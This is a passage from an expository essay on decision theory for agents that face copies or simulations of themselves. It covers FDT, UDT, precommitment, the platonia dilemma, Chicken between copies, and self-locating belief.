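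FDT's formula assumes that the agent already has a graph showing what would change with the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Anyone can draw the graph by hand for two exact copies, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for constructing one, and they describe finding such a method as perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. A CDT agent could in principle learn its causal graph from randomised experiments, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn the graph it needs.

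Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of UDT that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Starting with the best outcome, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent's algorithm returns this policy, the outcome is that", and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. This seems ideal for copies. Given the code of everything in both rooms, the agent can prove that it gets $1,000,000 if its algorithm returns "cooperate", without being told that the other player is its copy.

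The method can pick the wrong policy. Suppose it evaluates a program whose options are High, Med and Low, with outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and whose entire code is an instruction to return Low. One can prove in arithmetic, from the code, that the program does not return Med. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so one can also prove "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the search checks Med before High, it stops there and identifies Med as the best policy, although Med is worth only 2.

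An agent that reasoned about itself in this way could persuade itself to defect. If it proved that it was going to defect, it could then prove "if I cooperate, I get nothing" and treat that as a reason to defect. It could just as easily prove "if I cooperate, I get $1,000,000".

The proof-searching form of UDT avoids this problem when it evaluates itself, as Soares and Fallenstein report from work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. If arithmetic proved that the algorithm would not return Med, it would also prove that Med leads to the best outcome. Unless the search had already found another policy that leads to the best outcome, it would find that proof and return Med, so arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. If it had already found such a policy, the agent would lose nothing by returning that policy instead.

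This trick is impressive but narrow in scope. The algorithm has to determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in every case. It also requires certain outcomes, because it looks for proofs of what will happen. An agent that used probabilities would have to condition on its own algorithm returning something it does not return. That event has probability zero, and EDT already had trouble with such events.

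### Schwarz's objections

*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Schwarz, draws on his referee's report for a journal that rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Schwarz thinks FDT gives the wrong answer in the twin prisoner's dilemma, though he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. His more damaging criticism is that FDT lacks a usable account of reasoning from impossible suppositions. If an agent draws every consequence of a mathematical falsehood, anything follows, including that one of Newcomb's boxes contains a round square.

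He also doubts that an agent can make such a supposition and still have coherent probabilities. The agent would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, while treating the supposition as true. It would also have to decide what to hold fixed. Suppose the function in fact returns one answer to the twin prisoner's dilemma and another to a different problem. When the agent imagines a new answer to the first problem, it has to decide whether to imagine a new answer to the second as well. If it does, it might choose an act in the first problem because of the benefits of acting differently in the second.

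Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An FDT agent needs only a small part of that ability, because it has to answer questions such as how another player's prediction would differ if the agent's own function returned a different output.

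The comparison with mathematicians helps as long as the agent doesn't know what it will decide. But an FDT agent that can follow the argument for cooperating is almost certain of its output in advance. When it asks what would happen if it decided differently, it is like a mathematician asking what would be true if a theorem she has already proved were false, and mathematical practice offers much less guidance about that. If the copy is exact, the intended answer is that the copy's decision changes too and everything outside the two decisions stays the same, but if the copy is inexact, even the intended answer is uncertain.

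Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who cooperates here", since agents of that kind could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reply that this does not avoid the problem, because if the agent alone had used a different function, its copy would still have been running the old one. To preserve the match, the agent has to suppose that the copy's behaviour changes too, which is the step it was trying to justify.

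The proposal works better if the agent treats the supposition as evidence. Given that it is the kind of agent who cooperates, its copy is too. MacDermott and colleagues call this kind of theory updateless EDT, and think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the agent needs to know only how policies and outcomes correlate. Causalists will object to it as they objected to EDT, because it treats a policy as evidence about the other player.

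The two sides also dispute which of them is imagining something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse CDT agents of imagining that their act changes while their decision function stays the same. Schwarz answers that when a CDT agent considers a different act, its decision function returns that act in the imagined situation, so nothing impossible happens. This is a fair reply for a single agent, but with copies, the imagined situation also contains a second run of the same program on the same input that returns a different act. A hardware fault in one room could cause that, but then the two players would no longer be exact copies.

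Schwarz would rather get cooperation by building CDT agents that care about what happens to the other player. That is sound advice for a designer, but it leaves open whether a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate with its copy.

### What counts as the same computation

To use FDT, an agent has to know which other players' choices depend on the function it computes. This is easy when the others run identical code on identical inputs. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise its own algorithm if it were written in a different programming language or deliberately obscured. Such differences probably shouldn't matter, since two calculators can compute the same function even if one adds column by column and the other looks up its answers in a table.

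*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) adopts this broad standard. In its model, a dependence function takes the agent's policy and returns the policy of each "dependant", meaning anything whose behaviour depends on what the agent does. If the function returns the agent's policy unchanged, the dependant is in effect a copy. The model does not distinguish exact duplicates, which have the same observations as the agent, from players that merely act as the agent does in every relevant situation.

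Two agents can make the same choice without running the same computation. A rock with "cooperate" painted on it matches every agent that cooperates, but it would still read "cooperate" if the agent's function had returned "defect". An FDT agent should therefore defect against the rock, and likewise against a program designed to cooperate with everyone. A player that always does the opposite of what the agent does isn't a copy, but its choice depends on the agent's function as completely as a copy's does.

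| Other player | Agent's payoff if its function returns "cooperate" | Agent's payoff if its function returns "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Always cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Always does the opposite | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Only the exact copy gives the agent a reason to cooperate, but the agent could not tell the exact copy from the rock by looking at a long record of games in which both players cooperated. To do so, it has to know what the other player would have done if the agent's own function had returned "defect". Identifying copies therefore raises the same unsolved problem as supposing that the function returns a different output.

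Looking at the other player's code or design can help an agent judge whether their decisions will match, particularly if the two have a common origin. But many real opponents are neither exact copies of the agent nor as unrelated to it as a rock. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They would represent this with one arrow to the opponent's choice from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. In their version of the dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1.6, and defecting 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

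The calculation is easy because the problem specifies the 80%. Another player might have arrived at similar principles on its own, or be working from a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein say that a satisfactory theory would have to cover such players, including algorithms that never refer to the agent's algorithm, and that this seems difficult to do in general. The agent would need to know how often the other player's choice would change along with its own. It can't get this figure directly from how similar their code is, because two programs might differ in a million lines that never affect this decision, or in one line that reverses it.

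Schwarz gives an example of the trouble that shared functions can cause. Someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make their life miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore tells them to have children. Agents who follow FDT end up much worse off here than CDT agents, who don't have children and so avoid the misery.

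A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the story is inconsistent if every generation follows FDT and is certain to decide alike, because some ancestor must have had no such reason to have children, and the line would have ended there. Schwarz answered that he had in mind a match that is likely but not certain, which removes the inconsistency. A defender of FDT can still ask how anyone would know that a parent had carried out the same computation, but the example needs only a significant probability that he did.

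An agent can at least ignore most of those who share its decision function. Neal discusses a case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion that causes cancer also affects which decision rule people use when they choose whether to smoke. Someone making this choice may well share a decision function with many other people, but isn't affected by whether they smoke. Neal concludes that FDT should recommend smoking. Similarly, an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma only has to work out its relation to the other player.

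### Different inputs and errors

Copies running identical code are guaranteed to make the same decision only if their inputs are also identical. Suppose one player wears a red hat and the other a blue one. The FDT formula treats f(red) and f(blue) as separate quantities, so supposing that f(red) is "cooperate" does not by itself settle f(blue). Schwarz's question about what to hold fixed therefore matters in practice. An agent that thinks colour is irrelevant will expect the two outputs to agree, but colour is irrelevant only if the function ignores it.

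Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, which they note makes a difference in certain problems with several agents. Here the agent would compare four policies. If it is equally likely to have either hat, cooperating in both colours is worth $1,000,000 and defecting in both is worth $1,000. Cooperating in one colour and defecting in the other is worth $500,500, the average of $0 and $1,001,000. The agent should therefore cooperate whatever colour its hat is. This ranking assumes that the agent evaluates the policies as if it did not know its colour. An agent that took its colour into account would prefer the policy of defecting in that colour and cooperating in the other.

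Errors threaten cooperation less. Suppose the function's output is the same in both rooms, but each player has an independent 10% chance of pressing the wrong button. If the function returns "cooperate", the copy cooperates 90% of the time, and the agent's expected payoff is $900,100. If it returns "defect", the copy cooperates only by mistake, and the agent's expected payoff is $100,900. With these payoffs, an FDT agent should choose "cooperate" as long as the chance of an error is below one half.

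Topper observes that two agents running the same algorithm might both decide to toss a coin and then act differently. The algorithm deterministically settles the decision to toss, so their policies still match even though their acts may not. Randomising gives no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is essential in games that require copies to do different things.

### Twenty players and one prize

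In Hofstadter's platonia dilemma, twenty players each receive a letter inviting them to claim a billion dollars by telegram. A claim succeeds only if nobody else makes one. The players may not contact one another, and the winner may not share the prize.

Suppose the twenty players are exact copies. If their function returns "send", all twenty claim the prize, and if it returns "don't send", nobody does. Either way there is no winner. If each player has a private source of random numbers, however, the function can return a probability p of sending. The probability that exactly one player sends a telegram is then

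20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹

The formula includes a factor of 20 because any of the players might be the one who sends. Raising p makes a given player more likely to send, but makes the other nineteen less likely to all stay silent. The group's chance of success is highest at p = 1/20, where it is (19/20)¹⁹, or about 37.7%. Otherwise, either nobody sends a telegram (35.8%) or at least two players do (26.4%). Each player has about a 1.9% chance of winning the billion dollars, and so wins about $18.9 million on average. With n players and p = 1/n, the group's chance of success falls only slightly as n grows, towards 1/e, or about 36.8%.

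A player who rolls a twenty-sided die and gets the wrong number may be tempted to send a telegram anyway, since staying silent guarantees nothing will be won. Hofstadter replies that someone who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. He imagines a button for players who doubt their willpower, which rolls the die and automatically sends the telegram if the right number comes up.

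After a bad roll, a CDT agent holds the other players' behaviour fixed. If it expects them to follow the plan, it calculates a 37.7% chance of winning if it sends a telegram and no chance if it stays silent, so it sends one. An FDT agent chooses what its function returns after a bad roll, and that output applies to every player who gets one, nineteen out of twenty on average. If the function returned "send", all twenty players would send telegrams, so the agent chooses "don't send".

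Copies cannot take different roles without private random numbers or different inputs, however clever they are. Two deterministic copies start in the same state, so if they receive the same inputs, their states match at every later step. A communication channel doesn't help, because each copy receives the same message that it sends.

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* illustrates this with two games. In one, a player and its exact copy each name heads or tails, and both win if they name the same side. They always win, because both can choose heads for some arbitrary reason, such as alphabetical order. In the other, they win only if they name different sides. They win half the time if they toss independent coins, but never if they use identical random numbers. Yet swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" for one player turns one game into the other, and classical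 game theorists expect such relabelling to make no difference.

The puzzle is clearer if one thinks of the copies as pressing buttons. If both press the left button, whether they have made the same choice depends on what each copy's button is connected to, which neither copy can change. A commenter with a background in distributed computing, the study of systems of many communicating processes, added that reaching agreement and breaking symmetry are well-known separate problems in that field. A method that solves one doesn't necessarily solve the other.

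Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a similar weakness in FDT. If someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent always loses, while agents that use other theories may win. They consider the game unfair and suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent that has to act differently from its own copy. But they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

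A small difference between the copies is often enough to break the symmetry. If they have independent coins and can exchange messages, each can toss its coin n times and send the sequence to the other. They in effect agree that the copy with the smaller binary number takes one role and the other copy takes the second. This fails only if the sequences are identical, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ, or less than one in a thousand for ten tosses. An outside signal can also break the symmetry, as a traffic light does for drivers at a crossing, provided it shows the copies different things.

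Numbering the players' letters from 1 to 20 would solve the platonia dilemma completely. The shared function could return "send" for number 1 and "don't send" for the rest. Someone would certainly win, and a player who had not yet opened the letter would have a 5% chance instead of 1.9%. But when readers suggested such numbers, the penny games' author replied that copies that can see them need not act alike in the prisoner's dilemma either.

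## What an agent would commit to before being copied

Any change an agent makes to its own decision-making before being copied carries over to the copy. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that technicians will copy it on Tuesday, and that it will play the twin prisoner's dilemma against the copy on Wednesday. On Monday it can sign a bond that forces both players to cooperate. With the bond, each player gets $1,000,000. Without it, both will reason as CDT agents on Wednesday and defect, and each will get $1,000. Signing would cause both players to cooperate, so the agent signs. It would pay up to $999,000 of its winnings to be able to sign.

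Suppose instead that the offer comes on Tuesday night, after the copying, and that the bond covers only the player who signs it. The agent declines because it now faces the ordinary dilemma, where cooperating costs it $1,000 whatever the copy does. Its copy gets the same offer and also declines, so each ends up with $1,000. If someone had imposed such a bond on a CDT agent, the agent would pay up to $1,000 to escape it.

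Soares and Fallenstein, who describe the same reversal, point out that the agent has the same preferences both times. The difference is in how much its signature can cause. The date matters only indirectly, because on Tuesday night the agent would still sign a bond that covered both players, unless it was already more than 99.9% confident that the copy would cooperate. The bond also has to treat the players alike. An agent that cared only about the original would do better to bind the copy and leave the original free to defect.

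Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two meanings of "binding". An agent might have an extra option, such as the bond, that fixes its later acts, or it might have the willpower to carry out whatever it plans. Willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows CDT, because carrying out a plan to cooperate would mean departing from CDT on Wednesday.

### Rewriting the decision rule

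An agent that could edit its own program would not need a separate bond for each game, because it could replace CDT with another rule. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that it would choose to do, from then on, whatever causal reasoning would have favoured at the moment of the rewrite. The result is usually called "son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the new program, but both boxes if the predictor examined the old CDT agent and worked out what that agent would write.

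Suppose the agent rewrites its decision rule at noon on Tuesday. Technicians made one copy of the agent on Monday, and that copy is in a distant room, where it can also rewrite itself at noon. They will make another copy on Wednesday, from the rewritten program. The agent has to decide how its new rule will treat each copy. Let c be its credence that the Monday copy will cooperate.

| New rule | Expected payoff against the Wednesday copy | Expected payoff against the Monday copy |
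|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000c |
| Defect | $1,000 | $1,000,000c + $1,000 |

The agent writes a rule that cooperates with the Wednesday copy, which will inherit the rule, and defects against the Monday copy, whose program the agent can't change. In the distant room, the Monday copy reasons in the same way and writes a rule that defects against the agent. When the two meet, they get $1,000 each, though they would have had $1,000,000 each if both had written a more generous rule. Arbital notes that any agents the successor creates will go on treating the moment of the first rewrite as special. Descendants of the two agents would therefore cooperate within their own line and defect against the other, even if the lines differed only in their history.

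A prediction based on old code works like the Monday copy. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has the original source code of a rich trading agent and a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides. If the agent would use this chance to rule out paying, the researcher could predict that from the old code and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's prediction as fixed, and if the virus is coming anyway, a rule against paying only raises the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. So it doesn't rewrite itself, and on one way of drawing the causal graph it would pay $49 million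 to avoid the rewrite.

### Does wanting the bond make the act rational?

If a CDT agent would have signed on Monday, it is tempting to say that it should act on Wednesday as though it had. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests a "generalized precommitment": commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Meacham gives a precise rule of this kind, which he calls cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The agent scores each strategy by

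CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w), summed over the possible worlds w

where ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S, and iu(w) is the utility it initially gave to w. It then does what the best strategy says to do in its present situation, with no need for a bond or for willpower.

The supposition can be causal or evidential, and the difference matters for copies. Under the causal version, an agent cooperates with a copy made later, because the agent's strategy shapes what the copy will be. But if a factory produces two identical agents at the same moment, they defect under the causal version, because neither existed before the copying. Similarly, Meacham points out that a CDT agent can't influence a Newcomb prediction made before its birth, however early it binds itself.

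The opposing view is that it can be rational to bind oneself to an irrational act. If someone offers a fortune to anyone who believes that the Moon is hollow, it may be sensible to take a pill that produces the belief, even though the belief is false. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says that people who bind themselves turn their future selves into automata. By Wednesday, the bound agent is carrying out Monday's plan rather than deciding, so its cooperation doesn't show that a free agent could rationally decide to cooperate.

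Schwarz also doubts that it pays in general to become the kind of agent that takes one box. In his Newcomb's Revenge, the opaque box holds the million only if a demon has worked out that the agent would take *both* boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, which gives agents disposed to one-box in the ordinary problem $1,000 and those disposed to two-box $1,001,000. A commenter replied that such demons are rare, while people who reward trustworthiness are common. Schwarz answered that real people also care about their partners, their integrity and their reputations, so everyday cooperation may not involve Newcomb problems at all. Newcomb's Revenge is a good reason not to bind oneself in advance for every conceivable problem, but it is a weaker objection to the Monday bond, because that agent knows which game is coming.

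Causalists could also appeal to a principle that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended in 2004: if a decision theory leads to disaster only for agents that cannot bind themselves, the disaster is due to that inability and not to the theory. On this view, the CDT agent's $1,000 shows only how useful Monday's offer was. Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that offering agents a way to bind themselves creates a different problem, and that doing well in it does not excuse doing badly in the original. This seems right, but it won't persuade a causalist who thinks that an unbound agent with $1,000 made no mistake.

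### Plans an agent would choose but not carry out

The problem is a case of dynamic inconsistency, a mismatch between an agent's plans and its later choices. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz calls a plan choosable if an agent could rationally pick it from a set of complete plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally take each step when the time came. One would expect every choosable plan to be implementable.

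In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow describes an awkward case. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box the agent will end up with, $100 in the box after that, and a demand for $100 in the remaining one. Picking A and paying to swap it for B is worse than picking B at the start. But once a CDT agent holds a box, it values swapping $40 more than keeping, however confident it is that it will keep. It would save $60 if it could commit to not swapping. Schwarz replied that no plan in this case is choosable, because none is ratifiable, but he still found the case worrying.

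In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz examines in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the agent first chooses between taking only an opaque box and taking a transparent box as well. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor predicted that the agent would take it alone. Before the opaque box is opened, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

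| Plan | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

At the second stage, the agent trusts the predictor and bets "right". Knowing this in advance, the agent can reasonably take one box if it expects to, since it then gets $125 instead of $25. It can also reasonably take both if it expects to, since it then gets $25 instead of losing $75. But "both boxes, wrong" beats "one box, right" by $50 in each column, and "one box, wrong" beats "both boxes, right" by the same amount. Either way, the agent follows a plan that it knows is worse than another.

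Causalists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because they know that this leaves them $1,000 better off. Ahmed argues that if this reasoning is sound for single acts, it should also be sound for sequences of acts, where CDT violates it. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like someone else's. Two strangers who defect against each other would have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone. The reply is consistent, and it means that a CDT agent relates to its later self much as it does to its copy.

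Schwarz adds a variation in which the power to bind oneself does harm. The agent may now toss a fair coin to settle how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin lands. If the agent has to choose a complete plan, the only ratifiable one is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". That plan pays $125 if the box is full and $25 if it is empty, which averages $75 because the predictor can only guess. An agent that decides one stage at a time can settle on one box, bet "right" and collect $125. It could not choose those two steps as a single plan, because once it was sure the box was full it would prefer the plan worth $175. On the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, which requires an agent to take the best of its ratifiable options, the agent that decides in stages therefore does not carry out the plan it would have chosen in advance. A more permissive version,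 which allows any ratifiable option, also lets the agent follow the coin plan.

### When an evidentialist wants a bond

An EDT agent cooperates with its copy without a bond, but it defects if a screen first shows it what the copy has done, because its own choice is then no longer evidence about the copy's. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes a similar case, Viewcomb, in which the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing and must pay a fee to choose without looking. If an EDT agent looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because its choice is no longer evidence about whether the box contains the million dollars. It also knows that the predictor will probably have foreseen this. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, choosing without looking is worth $900,000 and looking is worth $101,000, so the agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

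A bond would be a cheaper solution. Before it looks, the agent can compare whole policies. If its policy is to take one box whatever it sees, the box is 90% likely to be full, so that policy is worth $900,000. The policy of always taking both is worth $101,000. The agent binds itself to take one box and can then look without losing money by it. (Updateless decision theory has the agent follow the best policy without a bond.) The drawback is that the agent has to leave behind $1,000 that it can see, and one time in ten it will knowingly walk away with an empty box. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based form of CDT that likewise does not condition on some observations, and considers this an advantage when an agent needs to give reliable assurances.

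Evidence can also create a correlation that misleads an EDT agent. Meacham discusses Arntzenius's example of an agent betting on ten baseball games, where the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because it would rather win $2 than $1 if told it will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if told it will lose. It expects to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees and expects to win $7. An EDT agent that could commit to its bets before hearing the predictions would bet on the Yankees too. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions, and that standard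 EDT breaks this rule while standard CDT doesn't.

In another of Wells's cases, EDT agents pay $2,000 to avoid seeing a light and lose $1,000 on average, while CDT agents gain $1,000, even though a fair coin gave everyone the same opportunities. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has found a single decision problem in which this is true. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports Ahmed's objection that the two kinds of agent start with different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where evidentialists are happy to compare winnings.

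Weatherson's own example avoids the objection. The agent sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon that can predict the agent's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. After heads, "up" pays 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if it doesn't, while "down" pays nothing, so every agent says "up". After tails, "up" pays 40 if the demon guesses heads and 28 if it guesses tails, while "down" pays 0 if it guesses heads and 44 if it guesses tails. An EDT agent says "down" after tails and expects 44, but its answers then reveal how the coin landed, so it averages only 42 over both results. An agent that always says "up", as one version of CDT recommends, reveals nothing and averages 127. Before the toss, an EDT agent would willingly commit to always saying "up".

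Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is wrong. If the payoff of 400 were less than 60, the EDT agent would do better than the other agent, yet that payoff is available only after heads, where the two theories agree. Which rule was best to adopt at the outset can therefore depend on payoffs that are irrelevant to the choice in dispute. Anyone who thinks a choice should depend only on what can still happen has a reason to distrust arguments from what an agent would have committed to in advance.

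An EDT agent that can design its successor has to ask whose choices its design decision is evidence about. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines a game in which each player can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice and Bob each deploy a program to play it, either one that always defects or an updateless EDT program. Two of the updateless programs would almost certainly act alike, and Alice's would cooperate. But Alice thinks that her choice of program is no evidence about Bob's, and that there is a 50% chance he will deploy the updateless one. She deploys the defector because she expects $5 from it and only $4 from the updateless program. If Alice and Bob were exact copies, she could expect Bob to deploy whatever she did. She would then choose the updateless program, expecting $9 from it and nothing from the defector. Likewise, an EDT agent would have a reason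 to sign the private bond on Tuesday night if it expected to see evidence later that would tempt it to defect.

### Chicken between copies

Some commitments help a player only if the other player doesn't make them too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver swerves** | 0 each | Driver −1, other driver 1 |
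| **Driver goes straight** | Driver 1, other driver −1 | −10 each |

In a game of Chicken against an ordinary opponent, a driver benefits from visibly committing to going straight, for instance by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The opponent then swerves, because swerving gives −1 and crashing gives −10. But if the drivers are exact copies in the same situation, they both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment and crash.

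Suppose the copies randomise independently and each goes straight with probability x. Each driver has the same chance, x(1 − x), of being the only one to go straight, so the expected gains and losses of 1 cancel out. That leaves only the crashes, which give each driver an expected payoff of −10x². This is highest at x = 0, so the best shared policy is always to swerve, which gives both drivers 0.

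Standard game theory gives a different answer. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the other driver goes straight with probability x, going straight is worth (1 − x) − 10x and swerving is worth −x. These are equal at x = 0.1, so in the only Nash equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each goes straight with probability 0.1 and expects −0.1. Both drivers swerving for certain is not an equilibrium, because either could gain 1 by going straight while the other swerved. An exact copy can't get that gain, because the other driver would go straight too.

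A CDT agent that could bind both drivers to one policy before being copied would bind them to swerve. Without that commitment, each copy goes straight if it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other will, and if both think so, they crash. Letting the copies commit before they play doesn't solve this, because if two uncommitted copies would both swerve, deciding whether to throw out the wheel is itself a game of Chicken with the same payoffs. A CDT agent throws out the wheel if it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that its copy will. An EDT or FDT agent compares −10 if both throw out the wheel with 0 if both keep it, and keeps it.

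## Agents who do not know whether they are the original or a simulation

A CDT agent has a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by simulating the agent. Suppose the predictor runs one exact simulation and fills the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes only that box. The simulation has the agent's memories and sees the same two boxes, so the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the original. Say it gives each possibility a credence of 1/2.

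If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If it is the real agent, it can no longer affect what is in the box, and taking one box forgoes $1,000. One-boxing therefore comes out ahead by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* opens with this example. With these prizes, a CDT agent should take one box even if its credence that it is the simulation is far lower than 1/2, as long as it is more than 1 in 1,001.

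The agent still reasons causally. It supposes that its output determines either the prediction or the real choice, without knowing which, and it holds the other fixed. An FDT agent supposes that its output determines both.

The argument requires the simulation to care how much money the real agent gets, because a simulation that wanted money only for itself would gain nothing from filling the real agent's box. The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If the simulated room had a flickering light that the real room lacked, the simulation would know what it was and take one box, so that the real box would be filled. The real agent would know that it was real and take both boxes, leaving with $1,001,000, and the predictor would have predicted wrongly.

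Many predictors would work without a simulation, for example by studying the agent's genes or past behaviour. The paper suggests that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even then, because anything certain to act exactly as the agent does deserves the same treatment as an exact copy. This is a much bolder claim, because a forecast based on a DNA sample has no experiences that the agent could mistake for its own.

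### Two selfish twins

Not knowing which twin they are doesn't make two real, selfish twins cooperate. Suppose an agent and its copy are in rooms A and B, and neither knows which room it is in. Whichever room the agent is in, cooperating costs it $1,000 and gives $1,000,000 to the copy in the other room. The agent wants money for itself, wherever it is, so under CDT it should still defect.

If both players wanted money for whoever was in room A, however, an agent with a credence of 1/2 in each room would expect to gain $499,500 by cooperating, as in Newcomb's problem. These players would share a goal, as the simulation and the real agent do, whereas selfish twins do not. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Each copy thinks "everything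 to me", so they disagree about who should get the money.

Lewis's argument that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem is only about how the agent's million depends on what the other prisoner does. An argument from self-locating uncertainty also depends on what the other prisoner wants. A causalist can therefore accept Lewis's equivalence and take one box against a simulating predictor, but still defect against a twin.

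*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that an AI agent among copies of itself may not know which copy it is, and that this can make cooperation easier to achieve. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions a case in which someone simulates an agent beforehand to check that it will be trustworthy in the real world. An agent that wants others to trust its real instance then has a causal reason to behave well in any situation that might be the test.

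### Dr Evil's duplicate

A selfish agent has a reason to act on its uncertainty when the consequences fall on whoever is acting. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has just created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same message and having indistinguishable experiences. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him.

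Elga concludes that the reader of this message should think himself as likely to be the duplicate as to be Dr Evil, and should surrender if his plans aren't worth the risk of torture. This holds under both CDT and EDT, because what happens to each man depends only on what he does himself. It makes no difference that the other will do the same.

The conclusion relies on a principle of indifference. If several people in the same possible world are in subjectively indistinguishable situations, someone who knows he is one of them should give equal credence to being each of them. Elga does not extend the principle to people in different possible worlds, so the principle doesn't require anyone to give a credence of 1/2 to being a brain in a vat. In Newcomb's problem, it supports a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation only if the agent is sure that the predictor runs exactly one simulation.

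To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no bearing on the duplication. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al. Elga's third and most controversial claim is that it should also be 10% if Al learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Write HA for his credence that he is Al and the coin landed heads, TA for Al and tails, and TD for the duplicate and tails. Then

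HA / (HA + TA) = 0.1 and HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1

so TA and TD are equal. With the first claim, this makes each of them 45% and splits the remaining 10% evenly too, so Al should think himself equally likely to be either man.

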